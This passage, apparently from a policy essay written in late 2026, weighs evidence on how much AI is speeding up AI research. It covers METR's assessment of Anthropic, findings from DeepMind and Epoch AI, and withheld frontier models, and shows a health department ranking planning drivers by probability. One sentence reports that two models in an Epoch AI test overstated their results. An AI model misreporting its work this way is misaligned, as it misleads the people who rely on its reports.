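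The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration and conclude that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This matches 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74. By the same formula, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.2 at the low end of METR's range (1.3 times) and 2.4 at the high end (3 times). All three results are below the Centre's threefold mark.

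The evidence is also hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The best-documented part is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's index of capabilities, but METR had no decisive evidence of what caused it, as EconoTimes notes in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

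Other evidence points to slower change. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later, the lab's chief said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, so the lab's view may be shifting. Also in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and both overstated their results.

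METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI also tried six models on ordinary tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

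*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. *AI 2027* projected that AI would complete 80 percent of tasks more than 100 times longer than those it completed at that rate in either company's data. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times too high. Part of this gap exists because METR's tasks differ from most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and that a program can check the answers, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. But a planner who wants to know when AI can run a research team needs a measure of real work, and by that measure AI is far behind what *AI 2027* projected.

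These findings can all be true. AI may speed up work with checkable answers, such as making code run faster, and still be poor at choosing what to study. Companies may also differ. Anthropic has said that Claude now leads about a quarter of the work on its next models, which leaves people leading the rest (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

The speed of the November revision may reflect overconfidence. The forecasters moved from even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029, the view of their most bullish member, to a likely arrival in 2027, largely because of one study of one company. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn their conclusions. New information is a good enough reason to revise a forecast, and METR had unusual access. Still, the news is a better reason to vary this driver than to fix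 it at a new date, because the uncertainty is so wide and so much was redacted.

### The best models are no longer the public ones

In *AI 2027*, the strongest models stay inside the company that built them for most of the story, and this has proved accurate. The figures Kaplan published include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The last was a clear improvement on the best model Anthropic had released, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 describes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models.

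Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios leave out access, so their readers will tend to assume that they can buy the best model in the world. GO-Science assumed that Britain would stay supplied, and so far it has. GO-Science allowed for the danger that a foreign government would restrict supply, but the first restriction came from developers themselves. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A public service that depends on American models could therefore fall behind even without a dispute between governments.

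Availability bias explains part of this omission, because outsiders can remember only the models they have seen, and secrecy explains the rest. Both also affect measurements of pace, since METR's published doubling time covers public models. If companies hold back more of their best work, progress will seem to outsiders to slow while it continues within the companies.

### Re-sorting three drivers for a plan to 2030

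Suppose a health department is planning in December 2026 for the end of 2030 and wants to keep three AI drivers constant. It first rewrites each driver as a statement that could turn out false, then gives the statement a probability and decides where the driver belongs. The probabilities below are rough judgements from the evidence so far, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Statement about 2030 | Probability | Place in the scenarios | Warning sign |
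|---|---|---|---|
| The world has at least three times as much AI computing power as in 2026 | 90% | The same in all, as a stated condition | Spending on computing at Anthropic and OpenAI falls for two quarters in a row |
| AI does nearly all the AI research at one or more leading companies | 60% | Varied | Outside evaluators confirm a twofold speed-up at a second company |
| No law or agreement has delayed the training of frontier models by a year or more | 75% | Varied | The United States or China writes a waiting period of 60 days or more into law |

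Computing power is the driver closest to a predetermined element. Companies have already placed orders and started building, and tripling in four years requires growth of only 32 percent a year, far below the recent rate. A fall in AI companies' market value could still interrupt this growth, so the department should state that the growth depends on avoiding a crash and test its plan once against one.

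The department gives AI research 60 percent because well-informed people disagree so widely. The AI Futures Project expects automation in 2027, while Google DeepMind had seen little speed-up by October. The warning sign matters here because the strongest evidence comes from a single company. If evaluators look inside two or three other companies and find nothing similar, the department should lower its figure.

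Of the two statements that vary, the third has the higher probability, and a group that sorted by confidence alone might treat it as fixed. But a probability of 75 percent leaves a one in four chance of a long delay, which governments can bring about. A health department is part of a government, so it has a particular reason not to take the absence of a law for granted. If frontier training did stop for a year, hospitals would have more time to adapt, and a plan that depends on buying the next generation of models would be late.

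If the three statements were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.75, or about 41 percent. They are probably positively correlated, since a long delay would make automated research less likely. That would raise the figure, but not above 60 percent, the probability of the least certain statement. A department that wrote all three into every scenario would therefore be planning for a future that is at best somewhat more likely than not.
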